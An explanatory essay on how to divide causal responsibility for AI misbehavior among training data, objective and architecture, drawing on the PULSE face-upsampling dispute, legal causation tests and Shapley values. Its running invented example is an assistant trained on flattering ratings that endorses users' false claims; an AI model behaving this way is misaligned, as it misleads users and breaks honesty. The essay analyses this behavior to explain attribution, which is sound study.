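# Dividing responsibility for learned misbehavior between training objective, architecture and data

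## What is being divided, and between which causes?

Learned misbehavior is harmful or unwanted behavior that an AI system picks up in training without anyone intending it. Examples include a face-recognition program that fails mostly on dark-skinned women and a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user believes. People who try to explain such behavior tend to blame the training data, the training objective, or the network's architecture. But none of these has any effect without the others, and changing any one of them would often have prevented the harm, so it is unclear whether it makes sense to ask how much of the harm each one caused. Lawyers and philosophers faced this difficulty long before machine learning, in cases where several people's acts combine to cause a single injury.

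### The PULSE dispute

In machine learning, the question became a public quarrel in June 2020, over a program called PULSE. Researchers at Duke University had built it to turn a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. Many different sharp faces shrink to the same blurred image, so no program can be certain to recover the original. PULSE looks for a realistic face that would shrink to that image. As Menon, Damian and colleagues explain in *PULSE* (2020), it searches the output of StyleGAN, an already trained face generator that converts lists of random numbers into portraits. PULSE starts from a random list, generates the face, shrinks it to the size of the input and measures how far the two small images differ. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference, and repeats this a hundred times. PULSE does no training of its own, so it can produce only faces that StyleGAN can generate,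 and StyleGAN had learned from a collection of portraits called Flickr Face HQ.

On June 20 a Twitter user gave PULSE a pixelated but easily recognizable picture of Barack Obama and got back a picture of a white man. Vice reported that an engineer who ran the program on his own computer had similar results, getting white women from pictures of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Lucy Liu.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the data the next day, saying that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." LeCun added that if the same system were trained on faces from Senegal, everyone would look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied that one cannot reduce the harms of machine learning to biased datasets. Others supposed that a different learning objective would have done far better, according to *Who's responsible?* (Yona, Ghorbani and Zou, 2021).

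Among the tweets that The Gradient collected, the most specific version of that claim came from the researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi. Penalizing squared errors in training pulls a model's outputs toward the average of the possible answers, while penalizing absolute errors pulls them toward the median. El Mhamdi predicted that the first penalty would make almost everyone look white and that the second might let more people look Black. This seems doubtful, because if well over half the faces in a dataset are light-skinned, the median skin tone is light, while the average shifts at least somewhat toward the darker tones. Menon and colleagues had also designed PULSE to avoid averaging over possible faces, because averaging produces blur.

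Menon and colleagues added a section on bias to their paper and tested several explanations. They varied the region of StyleGAN's number space that the program searches, and saw no effect. They also saw none when they restarted the search from many random points, in case the program was missing suitable faces. They then counted how often the search found any matching face at all. The rate ranged from 79.2% for Black faces to 90.2% for Latino faces, with white faces at 83.4%, and they judged this spread too small to be the main cause. The remaining explanation was StyleGAN itself, and they cited an analysis in which 72.6% of its generated faces were white and 10.1% were Black.

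This is good investigative work, but the same question applies to StyleGAN, which is itself a trained model with its own data, objective and architecture. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that generators of its type may exaggerate a skew in their data by failing to cover the rarer cases.

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, tested this on cats and dogs, where they could control the data. They trained a generator on 80% dogs and 20% cats and had PULSE use it to sharpen blurred pictures of both. At one resolution, PULSE turned 101 of 125 cats (81%) into dogs and 10 of 500 dogs (2%) into cats. When they reversed the training proportions, it turned nearly all the dogs into cats. These results supported LeCun's claim. But they also ran a second method on the same generator, one that picks at random among the possible originals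 according to their probability. At the same resolution as in the first test, it turned 70 cats (56%) into dogs and 59 dogs (12%) into cats. The two kinds of error were now roughly equal in number, though a cat was still much more likely to come out as a dog than a dog was to come out as a cat.

A simplified calculation of theirs explains why both things matter. Suppose that four animals in five are dogs, and that a certain blurred picture is twice as likely to arise from a cat as from a dog. The probability that it shows a dog is then

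0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3.

If 80% of the training pictures show dogs, a picture whose features are twice as common among cats as among dogs still has a 2/3 probability of showing a dog. A program that always outputs the likelier animal will output a dog, and if no picture is more cat-like than this one, it will never output a cat. If the data are balanced, the same picture has a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 2) = 1/3 of showing a dog, so the program outputs a cat. If the data stay skewed but the program chooses at random in proportion to the probabilities, it outputs a cat for this picture one time in three. Cats therefore disappear from the output only when the skewed data are combined with the rule of always choosing the likelier animal.

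This result did not clearly support either side of the quarrel, since Jalal and colleagues changed the rule for using a finished generator but not its training objective. In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) later compared five sharpening methods, training each once on racially balanced faces and once on a set with the skew of common face collections. One method was the least fair on the skewed set and the fairest on the balanced set. Another hardly changed, and none was fair by their statistical test. How much the data mattered depended on the method, so it is hard to judge the effect of the data alone.

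*Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (Hooker, 2021) makes the general case against the data-only view. Part of the case is practical, because rebalancing a dataset requires knowing in advance which traits will cause trouble and having labels for those traits and for everything that can stand in for them. This is seldom feasible for large collections of images or text. The paper also presents evidence that design choices shift errors onto particular groups. Compressing a network to save memory reduces accuracy most on rare groups. Some techniques that protect privacy by clipping training updates and adding noise to them reduce accuracy most on darker-skinned faces and on tweets in African-American English. The length of training also matters, because networks learn rare features late and miss them if training stops early.

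Hooker concludes that data and design together produce harm. In each of the examples, a design choice worsens a disadvantage that starts with a group's rarity in the data, which supports her conclusion but arguably nothing stronger.

The dispute is six years old, and newer image generators have overtaken the kind PULSE used. But its participants were arguing about several questions at once, and people who explain the failures of today's models still fail to separate those questions.

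### The factors

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and four things go into the process.

The training objective is the quantity that training pushes the model to increase or reduce. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge describe the simplest case, in which one picks the weights that minimize the average loss on the training set. The loss is a numerical penalty for a wrong answer. For a program that labels photographs, the penalty might grow with the program's confidence in the wrong label. An objective can also be a reward, which training pushes up.

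The architecture is the structure of the network, including how many layers it has, how large they are and how they connect. The StyleGAN that PULSE searched has 18 layers, two for each image size from 4 × 4 pixels up to 1024 × 1024. Designers can specify all of this before they choose any training photographs.

The starting weights are the values of the model's adjustable numbers when training begins. They may be random, but they often come from an earlier model. For example, when a company builds a customer-service assistant from a model that has already learned from web text, the assistant inherits habits that didn't come from the company's own data or objective. LeCun made this point about borrowed models in the 2020 thread. Someone who blames "the network" may mean its architecture or these inherited weights, which need different repairs.

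The training data are the examples, ratings or tasks from which the model learns. Flickr-Faces-HQ is a dataset of examples, and a file of people's one-to-five scores for a chatbot's answers is a dataset of ratings.

The boundaries between these causes are not always clear. Ratings, for instance, can become part of an objective. Some causes of harm also lie outside training, such as the search that PULSE performs on a finished generator, or a police force's decision to buy a face-recognition system.

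### Cause, amount and answerability

"The data were responsible" can answer any of three questions. Were the data a cause of the misbehavior? How much did they contribute, compared with the training objective and the architecture? And who should answer for the misbehavior, by apologizing, paying or changing what they do?

Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, discusses the PULSE dispute and separates the question of where in a system a bias arises from the question of who bears moral or legal responsibility for it. Knowing that the fault lies in a dataset does not settle whether the people who gathered it were careless. Stinson also gives an example that involves no machine learning. In 2020, school boards around Toronto assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then could not hire teachers fast enough. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited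 two extra weeks for school to start. The alphabetical rule, the shortage of teachers and the uneven spread of surnames were all causes, though nobody would propose changing the surnames. Stinson treats whether the boards should have foreseen the result as a grey area.

People confuse the question of what caused a misbehavior with the question of who is to blame for it, and they do so in both directions. In a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the makers of PULSE said that they did not want to "point fingers at anyone" and called implicit biases systemic. That remark is about blame and doesn't identify the causes. Hooker worries about the reverse, that the causal claim that bias comes from the data gives the people who design and train models a reason to treat it as somebody else's problem.

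The middle question, about amounts, is the hardest to answer, but it matters in practice. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, traces their harms to data, to modeling decisions and to the makeup and values of the people who build them. It treats attributing harm to its sources as fundamental to intervening and to assigning responsibility. A team that has money for only one repair would want to know which factor contributed most. But two people can agree on the result of every possible experiment and still disagree about how much each factor contributed, because they disagree about how to count an effect that needed several factors at once.

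A claim about what causes bias can also be about one trained model or about models in general. LeCun's first sentence was about machine-learning systems in general. After criticism, he listed five sources of bias (data, features, architecture, objective and deployment) and explained that his claim had concerned only "this specific work". The narrower claim could be true even if the general one is false, and the two need different evidence. Finding out why this generator makes white faces requires changing something about how it was built or trained, then training it again. A general explanation requires comparing many generators trained in many ways, and the result is an average that may not fit any one of them.

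### An example with invented figures

To compare ways of dividing responsibility, suppose a company trains an assistant that endorses its users' false claims. When a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, for example, the assistant agrees. The training objective, the architecture and the data may each have contributed to this behavior.

D, for data, is a set of ratings that favor flattery, because the people who scored the assistant's answers gave higher marks to those that agreed with them. The alternative is the same ratings corrected for accuracy.

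O, for objective, is hard optimization of a learned reward. The company trains a second model to predict the ratings, then trains the assistant to maximize the predicted rating. The alternative is to train the assistant to imitate good answers, using the ratings only to choose which answers are good.

The architecture, A, is a network large enough to infer the user's opinion from the wording of a question, and the alternative is a smaller network that cannot.

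Each alternative is a baseline, the replacement for a factor when we ask what would have happened without it. Baselines are necessary because training always requires data, an objective and a network. "Without D" therefore always means "with the corrected ratings instead".

The figures below are invented. Each is the percentage of test conversations in which the assistant endorses a user's false claim. We assume that repeating any training run with new random starting weights gives the same percentage, which rules out chance as a cause.

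In the pure case, the misbehavior forms only when three causes are all present. Ratings that reward flattery create an incentive to agree, hard optimization makes the assistant pursue it, and a large network enables the assistant to know what the user would like to hear.

| Factors present (pure case) | False claims endorsed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Any one of D, O and A | 0% |
| Any two of D, O and A | 0% |
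| D, O and A | 80% |

This is joint necessity, meaning that the outcome disappears when any one factor is replaced. Real systems seldom fit this exactly. For example, imitation can also pass on some flattery if raters marked some flattering answers as good. The mixed case allows for this.

| Factors present (mixed case) | False claims endorsed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| D | 10% |
| O | 0% |
| A | 0% |
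| D and O | 20% |
| D and A | 30% |
| O and A | 10% |
| D, O and A | 80% |

Here the faulty ratings cause some misbehavior on their own, while each of the other two factors causes it only in combination with another. In the full system, correcting the ratings lowers the misbehavior rate from 80% to 10%, using a smaller network lowers it to 20%, and training by imitation lowers it to 30%.

The effects of the factors taken one at a time add up to only 10 points. The other 70 are interaction, the part of an effect that appears only when factors are combined. From the same table, an engineer who blames the ratings can correctly argue that they are the only factor with any effect of its own, and a colleague who blames the optimization can correctly reply that 50 of the 80 points would not have appeared without it.

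## What do the but-for and NESS tests say when every factor was needed?

Courts usually use the but-for test to decide whether a person's act caused an injury that other factors also contributed to. Under this test, a factor is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Applying it to the invented assistant means replacing one factor with its baseline and keeping the other two. In the pure case, any of these replacements lowers the rate of endorsed false claims from 80% to 0%. The data, the objective and the architecture are therefore all but-for causes of the flattery, and the test gives no reason to call any one of them the real cause.

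### Why the differences are not shares

In the mixed case, each replacement lowers the rate without bringing it to zero, so the drops differ in size.

| Replacement | New rate | Drop from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected ratings instead of D | 10% | 70 points |
| Imitation instead of O | 30% | 50 points |
| Smaller network instead of A | 20% | 60 points |

The drops sum to 180 points, although the rate is 80. Each drop is a correct prediction of what one repair would achieve alone, but the drops cannot be shares of the 80 points because some points are counted in more than one drop.

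This becomes visible if one sorts the 80 points by the factors that each part requires. The faulty ratings produce 10 points alone. Combining them with hard optimization adds 10, and combining them with the large network adds 20. Hard optimization and the large network produce another 10 without the faulty ratings. That makes 50, and the remaining 30 appear only when all three factors are present. Correcting the ratings removes every part that requires them, which is 10 + 10 + 20 + 30 = 70 points. In the sum of the three drops, the 40 points that require two factors count twice and the 30 points that require all three count three times:

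10 + 2 × 40 + 3 × 30 = 180.

Dividing each drop by 180 would give shares of 39% for the data, 28% for the objective and 33% for the architecture. These shares add up to 100%, but the double counting remains, and someone would have to argue that this is a fair way to divide the factors' joint effect.

Epidemiologists are used to causal shares that add up to more than 100%. *The causal pie model* repeats an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, in which a lamp needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. The lamp won't light if any one of the five is missing, so each is 100% causative and the system contains "500% causality". Rothman's point is that the shares assigned to an outcome's causes have no fixed total.

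The classic medical parallel is phenylketonuria, an inherited disease. Patients have mutations in both copies of the PAH gene, which encodes the enzyme that converts phenylalanine, a component of protein, into another amino acid. According to *Challenges in Clinicogenetic Correlations*, patients who eat a normal diet develop severe intellectual disability, while those who start a low-phenylalanine diet early stay healthy or have only mild impairment. The severe disability therefore requires both the mutations and the normal diet.

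Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, point out that phenylketonuria nevertheless looks almost entirely genetic. Nearly everybody eats plenty of phenylalanine and few people have the mutations, so genes explain virtually all the variation in who gets the disease, and diet explains almost none. Yet the practical way to prevent it is to change the diet. In a population where everyone had the mutations but only some people ate much protein, diet would explain all the variation, though the disease would develop in each patient exactly as it does now.

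The same could happen with AI companies. If they all trained large networks and optimized hard, but only some used flattering ratings, the ratings would explain all the variation between flattering and honest assistants. If they all used the same flattering ratings and differed only in how they optimized, the objective would explain it. A particular assistant could have the same training history in both cases. How much of the variation a factor explains depends on what the other companies do, so it cannot be that factor's share of responsibility for one assistant's flattery.

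### A necessary element of a sufficient set

The but-for test requires a cause to be necessary given everything else that was present. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, trace a weaker requirement to the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who proposed in 1959 that a condition is causally relevant if it completes a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, developed the idea and named it the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that factor.

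In the pure case, the faulty ratings, hard optimization and the large network form a sufficient set, together with background conditions such as working computers. If any one of the three is removed, the set no longer suffices, so all three pass the NESS test. They also pass the but-for test, because when factors are jointly necessary, there is only one minimal sufficient set, meaning one with nothing superfluous in it. Wright and Puppe explain that when there is only one such set, every member of it is also necessary for the outcome.

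The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a close relative of the test. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), he considers experts who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. He argues they mean that the short circuit was an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that was itself unnecessary but sufficient for the fire, which he shortens to an INUS condition. The short circuit was insufficient because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. The whole condition was unnecessary because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. The faulty ratings fit this description too. They cannot produce the flattery alone, but they are an indispensable part of a combination that does, and a company could also have got a flattering assistant by instructing it to agree with everyone.

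### Two batches of bad ratings

The but-for and NESS tests give different results when the bad data are redundant. Suppose that the company in the pure case collected its faulty ratings in two batches, one in spring and one in autumn. With hard optimization and a large network, either batch alone produces the same 80% rate as both together. Correcting only one batch leaves the rate at 80%, so neither is a but-for cause. Correcting both lowers the rate to 0%, so the ratings as a whole are a but-for cause. An engineer who deletes one batch, retrains the model and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the batch was harmless, because the other batch may be enough to produce the same rate.

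Under the NESS test, both batches are causes. The spring batch, hard optimization and the large network form a sufficient set that does not include the autumn batch. Without the spring batch, that set no longer suffices. The same reasoning applies to the autumn batch.

Lawyers know this problem from the case of two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either fire alone would have destroyed it. In *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, West gives the example of two hunters who shoot a hill-walker at the same moment. Either shot alone would have been fatal, so the but-for test implies that neither was a cause of the death, which West considers unfair to the victim's side.

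Mackie's full account does not help here, because it requires that no other sufficient condition was present. If two bullets pass through a man's heart at once, neither qualifies as the cause. Mackie thought this matched ordinary speech, because people hesitate to say that either bullet caused the death. He left open whether to add a rule that would count both. Wright and Puppe reply that almost everyone does count both. Their view seems more useful for explaining a model's behavior, because an engineer needs to know about both batches to remove the flattery.

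Defenders of the but-for test have tried to repair it, for example by describing the outcome in more detail. The finished model's exact weights would have differed without the spring batch, so the batch is a but-for cause of flattery by a model with those exact weights. But nearly every training example changes the weights a little, so by this standard a soup recipe in the training data would also be a cause of the flattery. Wright and Puppe make the same objection using the example of an injured person's hat, which becomes a cause of the injury once the description of the injury includes it.

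Another repair, a formula used by German lawyers, tests the batches together. If removing any one of several conditions leaves the effect in place, but removing all of them does not, the formula counts each as a cause. This gives the right answer for the two batches, but not if the company also collected a harmless third batch about spelling. Removing any one of the three batches leaves the flattery in place, but removing all three eliminates it, so the formula counts the spelling batch as a cause. The NESS test does not, because every sufficient set that contains the spelling batch would still suffice without it.

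Under the NESS test, a factor can also be a cause even if it was neither necessary nor sufficient given the usual background conditions. If any two of three faulty batches would produce the flattery, no batch is a but-for cause, and none would have been enough alone. Each is still a cause under the NESS test because it is a necessary part of a sufficient pair, just as each of three votes is when a motion needs only two.

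Batches of unequal size are harder to judge. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses Wright's example of two factories that discharge 15 and 13 units of waste, when 14 units are enough to cause an injury. The 15 units are clearly a cause. For Halpern, whether the 13 units are also a cause depends on what the first factory could have done. If it could only discharge everything or nothing, the 13 units made no difference in any possible case. If it could have discharged 4 units, the second factory's 13 would then have decided the outcome. Wright and Puppe disagree about a case of this kind. Wright counts the smaller contribution by describing the larger one as "at least" a certain size, and Puppe refuses to. Training data raise the same difficulty, since an engineer can drop a batch completely or keep any fraction of it.

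### Beckers's formal version

The NESS test also depends on the word "sufficient", which Halpern thinks Wright never defined adequately. Suppose that Claire poisons a cup of tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for Pamela's death, so the poisoning passes the test even though it didn't kill her. Wright answers that the set of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern objects that the poisoning and the drinking already guaranteed her death, whether or not she lived long enough for the poison to work. Wright and Puppe respond that every condition in the relevant causal law must actually hold, so guaranteeing the death is not enough. Halpern suspects that making this idea precise requires a formal model.

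Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, defines NESS causes using a model made of equations, each of which determines whether an event happens from the events it depends on. The pure case needs only one equation, in which flattery occurs if D, O and A are all present. A factor is a direct NESS cause if some set of actual conditions is sufficient for the outcome with the factor but not without it. It is a NESS cause if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from it to the outcome. Beckers proves that every but-for cause is also a NESS cause under this definition.

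The chains create a new problem. Suppose a faulty batch of ratings sets off an alarm, the staff discard the batch, and the assistant turns out honest. The faulty batch caused the staff to discard it, and discarding it caused the assistant to be honest, so the faulty batch is a NESS cause of the assistant's honesty. This is hard to accept, because the assistant would also have been honest if the batch had been sound.

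In earlier work, Beckers and Joost Vennekens had in effect added a difference-making condition to NESS, though they did not then know of the connection. A factor had to be a NESS cause of the outcome, and its absence would not have been one. This excludes the faulty batch in the alarm example, but it also excludes too much. Beckers gives the example of a trainee assassin who shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. If the trainee had not fired, his failure would have caused the supervisor to fire, and the victim would still have died. Because the trainee's not firing would also have been a NESS cause of the death, the earlier definition does not count the shot that killed the victim as a cause.

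Philosophers call this preemption, and a company could easily face it. Suppose a company bought faulty ratings from one supplier but would have bought equally faulty ones from another if the first had failed to deliver. The delivered ratings are not a but-for cause of the flattery, and the earlier definition excludes them too.

Beckers's solution is to compare the routes by which the outcome comes about. A NESS cause now counts as a cause unless its alternative would have produced the outcome along the same route or part of it. The trainee's shot counts because it kills the victim directly, while his failure to shoot would have killed the victim only through the supervisor. The delivered ratings also count, because the alternative would have worked through the second supplier. The faulty batch in the alarm example still does not count as a cause. It led to honesty through the discarding,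 and a sound batch would have led there directly, without any step outside that route.

This is an improvement for cases with backups. It changes nothing in the pure case, because Beckers's definition, like NESS, counts every but-for cause as a cause, and all three factors are but-for causes.

### The degree of responsibility

All of these definitions sort factors into causes and non-causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, wanted something finer. They observe that a candidate who wins an election by 6 votes to 5 owes the victory to each of the six supporters in a way that a candidate who wins 11–0 does not. In the close election, every vote for the winner was critical, since the result would have changed if any one of those voters had switched. In the 11–0 election, a vote becomes critical only after five other voters have switched. Chockler and Halpern define a cause's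 degree of responsibility as

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the factor becomes critical. Each winning vote has a degree of 1 in the 6–5 election and 1/6 in the 11–0 election. A factor that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

Under joint necessity, every factor is already critical, so k is 0 and each factor has a degree of 1/(0 + 1) = 1. The three degrees in the pure case sum to 3. Halpern gets the same result for a forest fire that needs both lightning and a dropped match: each has a degree of 1.

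With the two redundant batches, the spring batch becomes critical once somebody corrects the autumn batch, so k is 1 and the degree is 1/2. The same holds for the autumn batch. These degrees are not shares of a total, since hard optimization and the large network each have a degree of 1 in the same example. Halpern remarks that the measure "does not act like probability at all". It is better to read it as a measure of redundancy. A degree of 1/2 means that somebody would have to change the factor and one other thing to stop the flattery. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check how many simultaneous failures a system can survive.

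Halpern calls the formula naive and considers others, such as 1/2^k, which falls faster as redundancy grows, and a version that weights some changes more than others. When k = 0, these formulas also give every factor 1.

The but-for and NESS tests need an outcome that either happened or did not. To apply them to the mixed case, where the factors are unequal, somebody must first decide what rate of flattery counts as the misbehavior. The table shows the results for four possible thresholds, with the actual rate at 80% throughout.

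| Misbehavior means a rate above | But-for causes | NESS causes | Degrees of D, O and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | D, O, A | D, O, A | 1, 1, 1 |
| 25% | D, A | D, A | 1, 0, 1 |
| 15% | D | D, O, A | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 5% | None | D, O, A | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |

With a threshold of 25%, hard optimization is not a cause, because the faulty ratings and the large network already produce 30% without it. With a threshold of 15%, it is a cause again but a redundant one, because the faulty ratings need only one of the other two factors to exceed 15%. An engineer can therefore rank the data first by choosing 15% or get a three-way tie by choosing 50%, and the tests provide no way to decide which threshold is right.

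### Causation before responsibility

When every factor was necessary for the outcome, the but-for test, the NESS test, Beckers's definition and the degree of responsibility all treat the factors alike. They identify the causes but don't rank them or divide the outcome among them.

Wright would not regard this as a failure. Wright and Puppe insist on separating two questions that lawyers often confuse. They first ask whether an act caused an injury under the laws of nature, and only then whether the person should be legally responsible for it, which is a question about norms. At the second stage a court may limit liability, for example because the injury happened only through a highly unexpected later event, or because one contribution was trivial beside another. Wright and Puppe complain that phrases such as "substantial factor" introduce judgments of importance into the causal question.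 Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, describe Wright's attempt to separate the two questions as the most successful and influential recent work in the area. Not everybody accepts the separation. West does, but mentions commentators who think that the meaning of causation varies with the legal context.

For learned misbehavior, it seems right to separate causation from blame and repair. If the ratings counted as more of a cause because the raters had been careless, or because ratings are easy to correct, nobody could use the causal finding as independent evidence about blame or repair. But an engineer may also ask how much the ratings contributed, and the separation leaves that question open. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees think it has an answer, and they derive numerical shares from the NESS test itself.

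## How can a set of joint causes be turned into shares?

In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) accept that being a cause does not come in degrees. Within a given sufficient set, a factor either was necessary or was not. But the same factor can be necessary in several sufficient sets. They measure a factor's causal contribution by counting the sufficient sets in which it was necessary and dividing that count by the sum of the counts for all the factors, so the shares add up to 1.

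The pure case has only one sufficient set, so each factor scores 1 out of 3 and gets a third.

In the mixed case, suppose that misbehavior means a rate above 15%. Three sets of factors then suffice: the faulty ratings with hard optimization (20%), the faulty ratings with the large network (30%), and all three factors (80%). The faulty ratings are necessary in every set. Hard optimization is necessary only in the first, because in the full set the other two factors exceed the threshold without it. The large network is necessary only in the second, for the same reason. The counts are 3, 1 and 1, so the shares are 60% for the data and 20% each for the objective and the architecture. These shares still depend on the threshold. At 50%, each factor gets a third. At 25%, the data and the architecture get half each and the objective gets nothing.

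Most users of the NESS test count only minimal sets. Braham and van Hees also count sets with superfluous members, and they defend this with the example of a five-member committee. A motion passes if voter 1 supports it or if at least three of the other four do. In the example, all five vote in favor. Counting only minimal sets gives voter 1 a share of 1/13 and each of the others 3/13, although voter 1 could have passed the motion alone. Counting all sufficient sets with at least one necessary member gives voter 1 a share of 11/23 and each of the others 3/23, which is much more plausible.

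Their method also handles causes that differ in size. If one firm dumps 2 liters of a toxin into a river, another dumps half a liter, and 1 liter is enough to kill the fish, they split the toxin into five half-liter units. Any two units would kill the fish, so each unit gets a fifth of the responsibility, and the firms get 4/5 and 1/5. For Wright's two factories, which discharged 15 and 13 units when 14 were enough, the method gives 15/28 and 13/28. Because interchangeable units always get equal shares, the method divides responsibility in proportion to quantity, whatever the threshold.

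Under joint necessity, splitting one factor into several raises its total share. In another example from Braham and van Hees, firm 1 dumps two toxins and firm 2 dumps one, and the fish die only because all three are in the water. Each firm's share is a half if we count firms, but firm 1's share is two thirds if we count toxins, which is the answer Braham and van Hees prefer. Now suppose that the faulty ratings in the pure case consist of two files, one for short answers and one for long answers, and that the flattery requires both. There are then four necessary factors with a quarter each, so the data's share rises from a third to a half, although the assistant and its training are the same. Braham and van Hees assume that each case has one appropriate list of separate actions. That seems reasonable for three toxins, but it is harder to defend for a dataset, which one can divide in countless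 ways.

### Orders of arrival

The Shapley value needs no threshold, because it divides the rate itself. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for games in which players can form coalitions. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Here the players are the three factors, and a coalition is any set of them.

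We can start with all three baselines and introduce the actual factors one at a time, crediting each factor with the resulting change in the rate. There are six possible orders for the three factors. The table shows the points that each factor adds in the mixed case.

| Order of arrival | D adds | O adds | A adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, O, A | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| D, A, O | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| O, D, A | 20 | 0 | 60 |
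| O, A, D | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| A, D, O | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| A, O, D | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 35 | 20 | 25 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values. Every row sums to 80, so the averages do too. The orders are hypothetical and unrelated to the sequence in which the company made its decisions. The method averages over them because no single order is a fair test. For example, the faulty ratings add 10 points if they come first and 70 if they come last.

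What a factor adds depends on which factors are already there, but not on the order in which those arrived. This allows a shorter formula. Write v(S) for the rate when the factors in set S are present, n for the number of factors and |S| for the number in S. The Shapley value of factor i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three factors it is 1/3 when i arrives first, 1/3 when i arrives last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways of arriving second. For the faulty ratings this gives

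1/3 × 10 + 1/6 × 20 + 1/6 × 30 + 1/3 × 70 = 35.

The 70 in the last term is the but-for drop from the previous section. In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) fault the but-for test for considering only what a factor adds when all the others are present and ignoring what it adds to smaller sets. In one of their examples, three firms poison a salmon pond. Firm 1 pours in 50 units of a chemical, firms 2 and 3 pour in 30 each, and anything above 75 kills the fish. Only firm 1 is a but-for cause, because the fish would still have died if just one of the others had stayed away. The Shapley value assigns two thirds of the damage to firm 1 and a sixth to each of the others.

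The pond has the same pattern of sufficient sets as the mixed case at a threshold of 15%, so counting as Braham and van Hees do gives 60%, 20% and 20% instead. Both methods start from the same facts and the same NESS causes. The shares differ because the Shapley value gives more weight to what firm 1 adds to the full set than to what it adds to either pair, while Braham and van Hees count every set equally.

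### Four axioms

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. When the rule is applied to causes, each axiom becomes an assumption about responsibility.

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole difference between the actual outcome and the baseline outcome. This treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to be divided among the causes, a view Rothman rejected when he counted 500% causality in a lamp. The baseline outcome need not be zero. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction. Neither brakes, so they are certain to collide. If both had braked, the first would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance, so the probability of a collision would still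 have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Neither car is responsible for that 0.12, which leaves 0.88 to divide. The first car gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first gave up a better chance of stopping.

Symmetry requires that two factors get equal shares if they add the same amount to every set of the other factors. No other difference between the two can justify unequal shares, such as one being unusual, carelessly chosen or easy to fix.

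The null-player axiom assigns a share of zero to any factor that never changes the outcome, whatever other factors are present. The harmless batch of spelling data from the previous section is an example. This is the least controversial of the four axioms.

Linearity requires that when two outcomes are added together, each factor's share of the total equals the sum of its shares in the two outcomes. Braham and van Hees reject this axiom for single events. They argue that combining two situations produces a new structure of causes, and that the shares in it need not follow from the shares in the old ones. Ferey and Dehez defend the axiom with the example of a lake where pollution destroys two fish farms. Firms A and B harm one farm, and firms B and C harm the other. Under a linear rule, each firm pays the same total whether a court settles the two harms together or separately.

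The defense seems stronger for rates of misbehavior. If half of the test conversations are about history and half are about medicine, the overall rate is the average of the two rates, so it would be odd if the points assigned to the data overall were not the average of the points assigned to it in each half. The objection is stronger for a single event, because a single event is not an average.

Work on AI systems often cites the Shapley axioms as a guarantee of fairness. For example, *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide the risk of an extreme event among the actions of many agents, compared with a baseline of actions that experts marked as safe. It concludes that the division is unique and fair. The axioms do imply that the division is unique, but whether it is fair depends on whether we should accept the axioms.

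### Dividing each interaction

In 1959 the economist John Harsanyi found another way to calculate the same numbers. He gave each set of players a "dividend", the part of the outcome that appears only when all its members are present. A set's dividend is its rate minus the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it, so one starts with the smallest sets and works upward. In the mixed case, the dividends are the parts of the 80 points identified in the previous section. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the factors that produce it.

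| Factors required | Dividend | To D | To O | To A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| O | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| A | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| D and O | 10 | 5 | 5 | – |
| D and A | 20 | 10 | – | 10 |
| O and A | 10 | – | 5 | 5 |
| D, O and A | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 35 | 20 | 25 |

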